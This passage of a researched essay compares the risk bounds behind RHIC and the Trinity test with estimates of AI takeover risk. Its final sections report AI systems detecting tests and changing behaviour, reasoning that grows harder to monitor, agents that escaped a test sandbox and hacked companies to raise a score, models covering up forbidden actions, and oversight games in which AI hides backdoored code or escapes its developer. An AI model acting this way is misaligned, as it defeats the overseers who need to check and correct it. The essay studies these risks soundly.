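| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon; iron hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in 10 billion | 1.2 |
| Moon; iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Moon; gold hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in 100,000 | 120,000 |
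| Stars; rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Stars; destruction over a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

In the original report, Busza and colleagues wrote that the bounds of one in 10,000 and two in 100,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues called their main result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

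### How does a bound differ from an estimate?

An estimate is a best judgment of how large a risk is, while an upper bound is the largest risk that the evidence still allows. The true risk may be far smaller than the bound, and Kent writes that RHIC's was exactly zero if current theory is correct. Dar and colleagues said they were overestimating the danger instead of estimating the risk, much as LA-602 had done with nitrogen. Better data can lower a bound without changing the danger.

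The Moon shows how weak a bound can be. Call RHIC's chance of making a dangerous strangelet r. In the case that gave one in 10,000, the Moon should have received about 10,000 × r of them, and the chance that it received none is

P(Moon survives) = e^(−10,000 r).

If r were 1, the Moon's chance of surviving would be too small to take seriously, so its survival proves that RHIC was not certain to destroy the Earth. If r were one in 10,000, that chance would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so the Moon's survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. Someone who wanted to be 95% confident could only conclude that r was below about three in 10,000. In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses that the committee took reassurance from the tiny probability for r = 1 and overlooked how fast it rises as r gets smaller.

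The claim about 500 million years contains a similar mistake. Two chances in 100 million over ten years is two in a billion per year, or about one expected catastrophe over 500 million years. If the risk were as large as the bound, the formula used for the Moon would give the Earth only a 37% chance of surviving a run that long.

Kent proposes that anyone relying on a bound should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that large. If they would not, the bound is not reassuring enough by itself, and the case for safety also needs other arguments. This seems right, since few people would run an experiment they knew had one chance in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. Compton's figure is worse than the collider bounds in one respect, because Buck presents it as an estimate, which would mean that the danger was real and that Compton knew its size.

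### The committee's retreat

After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues revised their paper. They improved each of the Moon bounds by a factor of ten, but dropped the comforting descriptions and wrote that they would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable. They also conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to start growing at RHIC, but decay in space long before a star could form around it. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, describes several such loopholes but accepts that they do not weaken the theoretical case.

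The committee still thought theory alone was enough, and it may well be right. But Kent objects that officials and the public had heard a different argument. As he understands it, the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report. He knew of no attempt to get new approval, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the old version.

The CERN theorists do not seem to have changed their position. Alvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replies that anyone comparing risks has to consider how bad each outcome would be, and that a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million dollars is plainly worse than the same chance of losing one dollar.

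Government agencies apply much stricter standards to other people than to themselves. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that American regulators of pollution and medicines often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started RHIC after its own laboratory's committee had described an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as comfortable. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the true risk from RHIC could have been far below the bound, but the committee was content with the bound as it stood.

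### Where does a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ come from?

Kent thought nobody would dispute that the government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, say through a radiation leak. He argued that a two-in-100-million chance of killing all six billion people is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. This follows from two common assumptions in the study of risk: that a gamble is no better than its average outcome, and that many deaths together are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. The main CERN bound was therefore too weak to justify running the experiment without supporting theoretical arguments.

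To find a limit that would be strong enough, he looked at British rules for burying nuclear waste. These kept the yearly risk of some accidents below one in a million, for events that might typically kill about five people. The rest is arithmetic:

5 deaths × 10⁻⁶ per year ÷ 6 × 10⁹ people ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Under those rules, the annual chance of killing everyone would have to be well below one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵). Including Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives makes the loss about ten million times larger, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year. Compton's limit is about three billion times looser than even the 10⁻¹⁵ version, although his applies to a single event and Kent's applies to each year of an activity.

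Much of that gap comes from the choice between limiting each person's risk and limiting total expected deaths. The British figures apply to the risk faced by the most exposed group of people, and Kent turned them into a limit on total expected deaths. Giving each person the same protection instead would mean a limit of one in a million per year for everyone on Earth, which is not far from Compton's number. But that would treat the death of humanity as no worse than the death of five people, as long as each individual's risk was the same. Few people would accept this if it were put to them that way, so counting total deaths seems the better choice, though it is an ethical choice that the waste rules do not settle.

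### The case against very strict limits

The obvious objection to a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is that hardly anybody could show that a new experiment met it, because the risk from a possible error in the argument would nearly always be larger. The Trinity test would not have met the limit, since nobody in 1945 could have justified that much confidence. If the rule applied to every experiment for which somebody could suggest a disaster, it might forbid most research into unfamiliar physics.

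Kent admits that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but thinks it is too early to conclude that they would stop all of them. He believes that more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have greatly lowered the risk bounds for RHIC. This is a good reason to do more checking, but it doesn't show that any amount of checking would have lowered the bounds to 10⁻¹⁵.

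Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser standard, known as the asteroid test. An asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity hits the Earth perhaps once in a billion years, so by this test an artificial risk below about 10⁻⁹ per year is acceptable because nature already exposes us to as much. RHIC's main bound from the stars, 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, would narrowly have failed. Taking a risk at Compton's limit once would equal the asteroid risk over about 3,000 years. Kent is unsympathetic to the test. He points out that everyone alive today will die of something, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. Engineers may also learn to deflect asteroids, which would make the natural risk avoidable.

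A stronger objection is that a fixed limit ignores what people lose by not acting. Kent partly accepts this, because a collider might lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that it might lead to unforeseen harm too, and that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. People who expect very large benefits can end up with very loose limits. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson saying that he might accept a risk of up to 2% from AI if it would answer humanity's greatest questions. That is nearly 7,000 times Compton's limit and, with today's population, means about 160 million expected deaths.

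For Compton, the cost of not acting was the chance that Hitler would get the bomb first. His choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let r be the chance that the bomb ends humanity, k the number of times worse that would be than a Nazi victory, and q the amount by which stopping the project would raise the chance of a Nazi victory. Ignoring everything else, going ahead makes sense only if

k × r < q.

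Compton's remark about slavery implies that he thought the end of humanity would be worse than a Nazi victory, but not how much worse. Suppose he thought it 1,000 times worse. If the risk of ignition was three in a million, going ahead would be justified if stopping raised the chance of a Nazi victory by more than 0.3 percentage points, and in 1942 a well-informed physicist could easily have believed that it would. If he thought it 100,000 times worse, stopping would have to raise that chance by more than 30 points, which is much harder to believe. By the time of the Trinity test, stopping could not raise it at all, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier.

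## What did war, deadline and secrecy do to the judgment?

Germany's surrender did not slow the bomb project. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, told The Real News Network that the scientists "worked harder" afterwards, under pressure to finish before Japan surrendered too. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, but Ellsberg says Rotblat did not tell his colleagues what he had learned.

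If the race against Hitler had been the reason for tolerating some risk to the atmosphere, somebody should have reassessed that risk when Germany surrendered in May 1945. No public document shows that anybody did. That may simply mean that people agreed with Bethe, who thought the risk was zero and so had nothing to reconsider. So it matters whether the war had influenced the calculation that made him so sure.

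### Did fear of Germany bend the calculation?

Ord thinks the physicists were vulnerable to motivated thinking, because a bomb would greatly benefit their country and they would have wanted to hear that it was safe.

The way the Berkeley group worked is some evidence that its members were not just looking for convenient answers. In *The Los Alamos Primer*, Serber (1992) remembered Teller arriving every morning with a bright idea and Bethe refuting it overnight. Teller's favourite idea was the hydrogen bomb, which he at first thought would be easy to build. Bethe pointed out that the burning deuterium would lose its heat to radiation, especially quickly through the inverse Compton effect. LA-602 later used the same physics to argue that air could not burn. So the arguments that made the fission bomb look safe also made a weapon that the group found exciting look harder to build.

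In Serber's account, whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere was "a question only for a few hours". That left little time for the war to influence the answer, but it was also very little time to spend on a possible catastrophe. Serber says some of the group's fission results that summer came within 10% of the final ones by "pure luck", because "There was an even number of mistakes." He was writing fifty years later and thought Teller, who had raised the ignition question, "a disaster to any organization", so he may have made the scare sound sillier than it was. But Bethe also remembered dismissing it quickly.

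Fear of Germany had a clearer effect on the case for going ahead. Ord points out that a secret German bomb could have set off the same disaster. If an American bomb could have ignited the nitrogen in the air, a similar German bomb could have too, so stopping the American project would have prevented the disaster only if nobody else went on to test a bomb.

The inequality in the previous section, k × r < q, can include this. There, r was the risk to humanity, k how many times worse its end would be than a Nazi victory, and q how far stopping would raise the chance of that victory. If g is the chance that somebody else would have tested a bomb anyway, going ahead makes sense when

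k × r × (1 − g) < q.

In the earlier example with k at 100,000, the threshold for q was 30 percentage points. If Germany had an even chance of testing its own bomb, the threshold would fall to 15 points. A rival therefore makes a risky project easier to justify, even to someone who cares mainly about human survival. Having a rival is also a reason to share bad news. If Bethe had found that air would burn, the Americans would have wanted German physicists to know, but telling them would have revealed the American project.

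Germany's surrender removed this argument for going ahead. Ending the war with Japan sooner might still save many lives, but that was a weaker reason to risk ending humanity than preventing a Nazi victory. Money was another reason to go ahead. The introduction to Serber's book reports that Groves was among those who believed only using the bomb could justify its cost to Congress.

Some scientists did object that spring and summer. A committee in Chicago under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, argued against using the bomb in the war, and the physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition. Ellsberg describes them as worried about the destruction of cities and a nuclear arms race, and he mentions no objection about the atmosphere. They were looking for reasons to hold back, so they had probably either accepted Bethe's answer or never heard the question.

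### What did Heisenberg tell Speer?

German leaders apparently heard about a similar danger in 1942. Ord quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether nuclear fission could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and Heisenberg gave him no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might turn into "a glowing star". Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but he did not expect to live to see it.

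When Ellsberg retold the story to The Real News Network, he described the danger as atmospheric ignition. His interviewer later concluded that Hitler had refused a risk the Americans were willing to take.

Speer's account does not support that conclusion. Ord notes that the Germans worried about a runaway fission reaction, whereas Teller worried about fusion. Speer also writes that Hitler already saw little profit in the subject. Ellsberg himself says that a bomb would have taken longer than the three years in which Hitler wanted to end the war, which was reason enough not to build one.

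Speer is also a doubtful witness. He published his memoirs in 1969, after twenty years in prison for war crimes, and was reporting private conversations that nobody else could easily check. Even if he reported Heisenberg correctly, Heisenberg may have had other reasons for being vague. Ellsberg says Heisenberg indicated that he was reluctant to see Hitler get a bomb, though American physicists strongly objected to this idea. At most, the story shows that a head of government heard about an unresolved danger and disliked it, but he never had to decide whether to give up a bomb within his reach.

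### Why 16 July?

Groves ordered the Trinity test for 16 July because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam to negotiate over postwar Europe and the war with Japan. The conference opened the next day. Carr writes that Truman needed to know before the talks whether he had a working atomic bomb.

The hurry affected the preparations. There were too few good blocks of explosive for both the Trinity bomb and the trial two days earlier, so Kistiakowsky spent most of a night drilling into faulty ones with a dentist's drill and filling the air gaps with molten explosive.

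The deadline probably had no effect on the ignition calculation, which Bethe had done three years earlier. But it left no time to measure the nitrogen reaction. Waiting for a measurement would have meant missing both Potsdam and the end of the war, and nobody is known to have suggested it.

The same people, on the same schedule, also had to deal with fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud after an explosion. They knew this danger was real, so their handling of it is better evidence than the ignition assessment of what the deadline could do to their judgment.

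### Fallout on the same schedule

On 7 May 1945 the Trinity team rehearsed by blowing up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with a tube of radioactive liquid. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98% of the radioactive material went up into the sky, much more than anyone had predicted. He later concluded that very little of it had probably reached the ground.

Oppenheimer was just as confident about the real test. About three weeks beforehand, he wrote that no community would receive a serious dose under "even the most extreme assumptions". He did not expect any measurable exposure outside the area the project controlled.

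The project still prepared for an evacuation. It had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready, along with a false press release blaming the evacuation on exploding gas shells. Two days before the test, Hempelmann and two army doctors set an upper limit of 75 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use) over two weeks, and an evacuation threshold of 15 roentgens an hour. Carr puts today's limit for an American Department of Energy worker at about 5 roentgens a year.

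The planners had chosen 4 a.m. for the test so that most people nearby would be asleep and would not see the flash, but a storm arrived during the night. Rain was the main worry because it could bring a lot of radioactive debris down on a small area, and firing on time would have heavily contaminated much of the surrounding country. If they had waited for a better day, Truman would have entered the Potsdam talks without knowing whether the bomb worked. Groves and the other leaders gave up some secrecy to make the test safer by delaying it until 5.30 that morning, when the forecast was "possible but not ideal".

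Three hours after the explosion, a monitor in a canyon about 20 miles away measured 20 roentgens an hour, which was above the evacuation threshold. Half an hour later Joseph Hoffman, the only person with authority to order an evacuation, measured 15 roentgens an hour at another spot. He did not order one, because the high readings seemed to be in uninhabited areas.

In fact, a couple named Ratliff lived with their young grandson about a mile from the canyon. Officials had tried to map every household in the region but had missed theirs, and the doctors found the family only the next day. The doctors left the family there for the time being because the radiation was by then relatively low. They thought rain on the evening of the test had carried radioactive material into the family's drinking water. Hempelmann later estimated that the Ratliffs received 49.4 roentgens over six weeks, which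 was below the limit but about ten times what a Department of Energy worker may now receive in a year.

The family's dogs developed sores, and the government bought dozens of cattle, some with radiation injuries, from local ranchers. Carr reports no obvious injuries to people, and decades afterwards Hempelmann said, "We were just damn lucky." Cancers could still have developed later, but in 2020 the National Cancer Institute concluded that the doses were too uncertain to estimate firmly how many the test had caused.

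Oppenheimer's fallout forecast failed within hours, despite its extreme assumptions. That is a good reason not to accept his confidence as evidence without seeing the calculation behind it. The failure does not make the ignition calculation less sound, because fallout depends on wind, rain and where people live, none of which affect ignition.

### Who knew about the danger?

Very few people could see the ignition calculation. Ord remarks that a typical academic paper receives more outside review than the ignition problem did during the war.

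Elsewhere in the wartime programmes, isolation let serious mistakes survive for years. For two years the Americans considered only uranium bombs that used slow neutrons, until the British explained in 1941 that the heat would drive the uranium apart too soon for such a bomb to work. British and German physicists both mismeasured graphite and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans never found out. Serber had also heard that the estimates of Gregory Breit, who ran the American work on bomb design before Oppenheimer, were wrong by orders of magnitude. Breit was so secretive that nobody learned how he had reached them.

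Bethe's answer was right despite the secrecy, but secrecy meant fewer people could have caught a mistake like these if he had made one.

The worry also spread despite the secrecy. Serber complained that Oppenheimer had mentioned ignition to Compton on the telephone, and that Compton "didn't have enough sense to shut up about it". The question then "somehow got into a document that went to Washington". Every so often somebody there noticed it and sent an inquiry down the chain of command, so "the thing never was laid to rest".

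Serber does not identify the document, which could have been Oppenheimer's classified memorandum of August 1942 or something Compton wrote. The officials who read it seem to have learned about the fear without learning why Bethe had dismissed it, or at least without finding his reasons convincing. Serber evidently found their questions a nuisance, but the questions were the closest thing the project had to an outside check.

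They also count against Ellsberg's claim, in his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine*, that there is no historical evidence that the scientists ever told civilian leaders about the danger. If Serber is right, somebody in Washington knew, though it may have been an army officer. Conant, a civilian, knew by the time of the test, as his fright at the flash shows.

Ellsberg's claim is much stronger for the people above Conant. No public record seems to show that anyone told Roosevelt, Truman or Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, about the ignition question before the test. Teller's letter to Fermi ended up among the papers of two of Stimson's aides, but he wrote it three months after the test. Bethe's reassurance to senators, which Time reported, also came after the war. A conversation might have left no record, and the classified memorandum could still change this conclusion. On the present evidence,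 though, it is quite possible that no president knew the scientists had raised the question.

Congress and the public had no say either. Ellsberg complains that not one scientist told them what was coming. Eugene Rabinowitch, a member of Franck's committee, later wrote that he had spent sleepless nights in 1945 wondering whether to reveal the bomb to the public. Szilard needed Albert Einstein's help to reach Roosevelt that year, but could not tell him why because Einstein had no security clearance. Anyone who wanted to raise the alarm about the atmosphere would have faced the same rules, though neither man was trying to do that. Johnson points out that American agencies still largely decide for themselves whether their experiments are safe enough.

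### Would they have stopped?

According to Norris's summary in *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age* (2018), Ellsberg thinks there was genuine uncertainty at the time, and that the physicists, who were intelligent and rational men, knowingly accepted a "negligible" but real chance of disaster in the name of national security.

Part of the case rests on a remark attributed to Fermi. Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*, a set of notes on a talk by Ellsberg, quotes him as saying that only a miracle would make the bomb blow up everything, and that the chance of a miracle was 10%. This may be the source of the 10% figure that Matheny repeated. If Fermi meant it, the project went ahead at a risk more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. But the remark sounds like another of his jokes, and the notes are careless, wrongly dating the first atomic bomb test to 1954.

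The people who understood the calculation probably thought the risk was zero or close to it. If so, they never had to weigh the bomb against a serious risk of igniting the atmosphere, and we can infer little from their decision to test about what they would have done with a worse answer. Proof that the air would burn would surely have stopped them. It is much harder to guess what they would have done if Bethe had put the odds at one in a thousand, or had said that he could not tell.

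Compton's limit suggests that he would have stopped, but he is only known to have stated it in 1959, when he no longer had to act on it. The timing of any bad news would probably have mattered a great deal. Bethe gave his answer in the summer of 1942, before there was a Los Alamos or a test date, when stopping would have been cheap. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of work and $1.8 billion in the next three.

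By July 1945, anyone with a new doubt would have had to convince Groves, who refused to let concerns about fallout delay the test by even a day. He might have acted differently if he had thought everyone on Earth was in danger, himself included, and not just some ranching families. But he would have heard the warning from a few physicists, about a calculation he could not check, when the president was already in Germany.

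## How far does building AGI resemble testing the bomb?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

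akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatories' public comments that day. In one of them Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that American companies could probably agree to slow down, and that an arms race with China worried him much more. He used the Manhattan Project as his warning. Its scientists "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere", he wrote, but tested the bomb anyway. Zhao fears that competing governments will take similarly excessive risks with AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) repeated the comparison two days later.

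A reply posted online in August said that Zhao had the history wrong. Its author agreed that the physicists had raised the danger themselves but denied that they were still unsure about it when they tested the bomb and went through LA-602 step by step to show why the air could not burn.

The reply is mostly right. Zhao's sentence describes the summer of 1942 fairly well, but not the Trinity test. The gas in question was nitrogen, not oxygen, and the people who had followed the calculation did not expect the atmosphere to ignite in July 1945. But LA-602 dates from a year after the test, so it is not evidence of what anyone knew beforehand, and Compton had never seen the calculation.

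Zhao's fear about AI doesn't depend on the history, since governments could take reckless risks in a race even if the physicists did not. The history matters more for judging what kind of precedent Los Alamos sets. The people there who understood the danger thought they had ruled it out before they went ahead, whereas Zhao worries that an AI project might go ahead without doing so. Whether an AGI project would resemble Los Alamos in this respect depends largely on whether anyone can rule out an AI catastrophe the way Bethe ruled out igniting the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

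### Is there anything to calculate with?

Bethe could answer Teller quickly because he already had the physical laws he needed. LA-602 used the same laws to set an upper limit on the nitrogen cross section, which nobody had measured.

AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction. They also have no theory of intelligence with foundations like those of nuclear physics, and nobody has experience of dealing with something more intelligent than every human. Fortune (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that "we have no idea how to control systems more intelligent than ourselves".

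The nearest thing AI research has to laws of nature is its scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as holding across six orders of magnitude of model size. It also warns that they are regularities in past results, "not mathematical guarantees", and may break down beyond the range that developers have tried.

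Scaling laws predict technical scores, which do not show what a system will do with its abilities. Nor do they reliably predict whether people will find a model worth using. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

Another signatory of the July letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared AI systems that build better AI systems to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The comparison is a good one, but while a reactor physicist can measure whether each fission causes more than one other, AI researchers have no agreed way to measure the equivalent.

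Häggström's argument about self-preservation is something like Teller's suggestion that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, since it describes how AGI could cause a disaster. It gives no estimate of how likely the disaster is, and people who think it unlikely cannot produce a calculation to support their view.

### How large are the estimates?

Without a theory, researchers rely on judgment. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many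 people would die.

In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published the following week (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He put the risk over three years near 50%, assuming the companies take no proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

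The table compares these figures, and two older ones that AI Impacts collected, with the limit of three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

| Who | What they estimated | Probability | Multiple of Compton's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-described AI optimists, 2023 | Catastrophic AI takeover | about 1% | 3,300 |
| Median AI researcher in a 2022 survey | Extinction or a similar catastrophe | 5–10% | 17,000–33,000 |
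| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover within a year | about 10% | 33,000 |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover within three years, if companies take no proactive steps | near 50% | 170,000 |

Atmospheric ignition would have killed everyone, while some people might survive an AI takeover, so a risk limit set for the first need not apply to the second. But even someone who thought a takeover only a hundredth as bad as extinction would find the optimists' 1% more than 30 times too high by Compton's standard.

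The AGI estimates are also much less reliable than they look in a table. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, and the chance of a takeover on that course is well above 10%, he must think that superintelligence, once built, would have a more than 30% chance of leading to a takeover within the year. Someone who put both the arrival of superintelligence and the failure to control it at one in ten would get 1%, and no existing theory could show which of them was right. In the 2022 survey, the median answer ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how the question was worded, whereas the Los Alamos calculation rested on physical quantities, such as the charge on a nitrogen nucleus, that don't depend on wording.

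For the bomb, the only remaining doubt was whether the safety argument contained a mistake. AI developers have no comparable argument, and they would need one before checking for mistakes could make their risk small.

### What is the Compton constant?

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to replace such guesses with a calculated Compton constant, his name for the probability of losing control of an AI system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he told The Guardian. The newspaper reported that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hopes that if several companies agree on a figure, their agreement will create the political will for global safety rules.

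*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), by Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT, is about one proposed way of preventing a loss of control. In this approach, called scalable oversight, weaker AI systems that people trust supervise stronger ones that they do not.

The paper treats supervision as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the system trying to get past it. Engels and colleagues had many pairs of language models play each other and gave every model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

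chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

Next they compared skill at each game with general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability to play a game, and that its skill then rises in a straight line before levelling off. If the line is steeper for Guards than for Houdinis, supervision gets easier as models get smarter. In one game, where the Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a computer program, the Houdini's line was much steeper.

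Finally, the paper models a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the system that people are worried about. Every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and the paper looks for the number of checks that gives the highest overall chance of success. The table shows that highest chance for a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

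| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

Oversight fails about 90% of the time in the last two games, which is presumably where Tegmark's figure comes from. The paper doesn't offer 90% as the constant's value. It describes the games as relatively simple and suggests that the method could estimate the constant once somebody applies it to more realistic settings.

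The figure depends heavily on the choice of game. In Debate the failure rate is lower, at 48%, but a judge who flipped a coin would do almost as well. The figure also depends on the 400-point gap, and a wider gap usually makes oversight less likely to succeed.

The paper itself lists most of the other weaknesses. The Houdinis were ordinary models that the researchers told to misbehave. In Wargames, a third language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. Smarter Houdinis were hardly any better at this game. The hidden code was often obvious to human readers. The experiments tested only single links, and the results for chains assume that one failure does not make the next more likely.

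Some of these shortcuts probably overstate the danger, because a real company would have more than one safeguard and might notice a failure in time to shut the system down. Others could understate it, since a real system might be far more than 400 points ahead of its overseer. Unlike LA-602's deliberate exaggerations, the errors in the 90% figure run in both directions, so the actual risk could be higher or lower. The research seems more useful for comparing methods of oversight than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

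Engels and colleagues acknowledge that there is little agreement on the probability of losing control. They cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it close to zero, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks loss of control would be the default.

The name is also an odd choice. The paper gives Compton's figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the number in Buck's article, and the wartime physicists probably never calculated a probability, which is what Tegmark is asking AI companies to do.

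### How often does the question come back?

After Trinity, nobody had to worry much that another fission bomb of the same size would ignite the atmosphere. The question came up again with hydrogen bombs because they were much more powerful, but physicists could say which quantities had changed and put the new values into the old equations.

AI developers have to judge whether their work could cause a catastrophe far more often than Los Alamos did. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the July letter that new models arriving every couple of weeks would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint to prevent new risks every few months.

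Even a modest risk adds up when people take it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues express this as a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half. If each round carries a risk p and the rounds come at intervals of τ, then

half-life = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p).

With a risk of 10% per round, the half-life is between six and seven rounds. If developers produced a new generation of models every six months, the half-life would be a little over three years. At 1% per round it would be about 34 years, and at Compton's limit more than 100,000 years.

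The formula assumes that p never changes, which is unlikely. Developers may get better at control, or the systems may get harder to control, and early successes do not show which is happening. A system too weak to take over will not do so whatever its goals are, so its good record is weak evidence about a stronger successor. Physicists assessing a bigger bomb at least knew that the relevant quantities were temperature and yield, and how far the bomb fell short of igniting the atmosphere. Christiano thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" ability within a few months, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Developers may not know beforehand when those months will come.

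### Does good behaviour in tests carry over?

AI developers have one large advantage over the physicists. They can build a weak system, see how it fails and try to fix it before they build a stronger one, whereas the physicists could not test ignition on a small part of the atmosphere.

Alignment results so far are better than many people expected. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, says he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, including deception, flattery and obeying users who try to trick it into breaking its rules. The agents searched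 the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and tried again. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements also held on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents did better than 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

Other evidence from the same company points the other way. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He explains that attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's AI model, often change its behaviour only in narrow circumstances. He also mentions cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

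The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew about and had public tests for, so the agents could see when they were succeeding. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research in general is "enormously challenging". A fix for a known fault may work well on similar tests and somewhat larger models but not on a fault nobody has thought to test for.

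Bethe could argue that a fission bomb stayed within the range of what physicists had already studied in the laboratory. Nobody can argue this about superintelligence, because the most worrying systems are more capable than any yet tested. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI safety at Google, said in his comment on the July letter, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

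### Does the hazard change when people study it?

Nitrogen nuclei collide in the same way whether or not a physicist is measuring them, but an AI system may behave differently when it is tested. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can detect tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator is looking for. A good result may therefore mean that a system is safe or only that it has detected the test, and the second explanation becomes more likely as systems become more capable.

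Developers have tried to get around this problem by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Lindsey reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team now puts more effort into inspecting a model's internal activity directly, which might reveal reasoning the model doesn't write out.

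Testing an AI system can also cause harm. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. An experiment at Oak Ridge to measure the nitrogen reaction could have given a wrong answer, but it carried no comparable risk of escape.

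Developers can roughly follow LA-602's policy of exaggeration by assuming that a system is trying to escape and asking whether their safeguards would still hold, much as Engels and colleagues did in their games. It is harder for them to know how far to exaggerate. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could assume that every pair of nuclei that touched would react, and know that reality was no worse than that, but nobody knows the corresponding limit on what a superintelligent system could think of.

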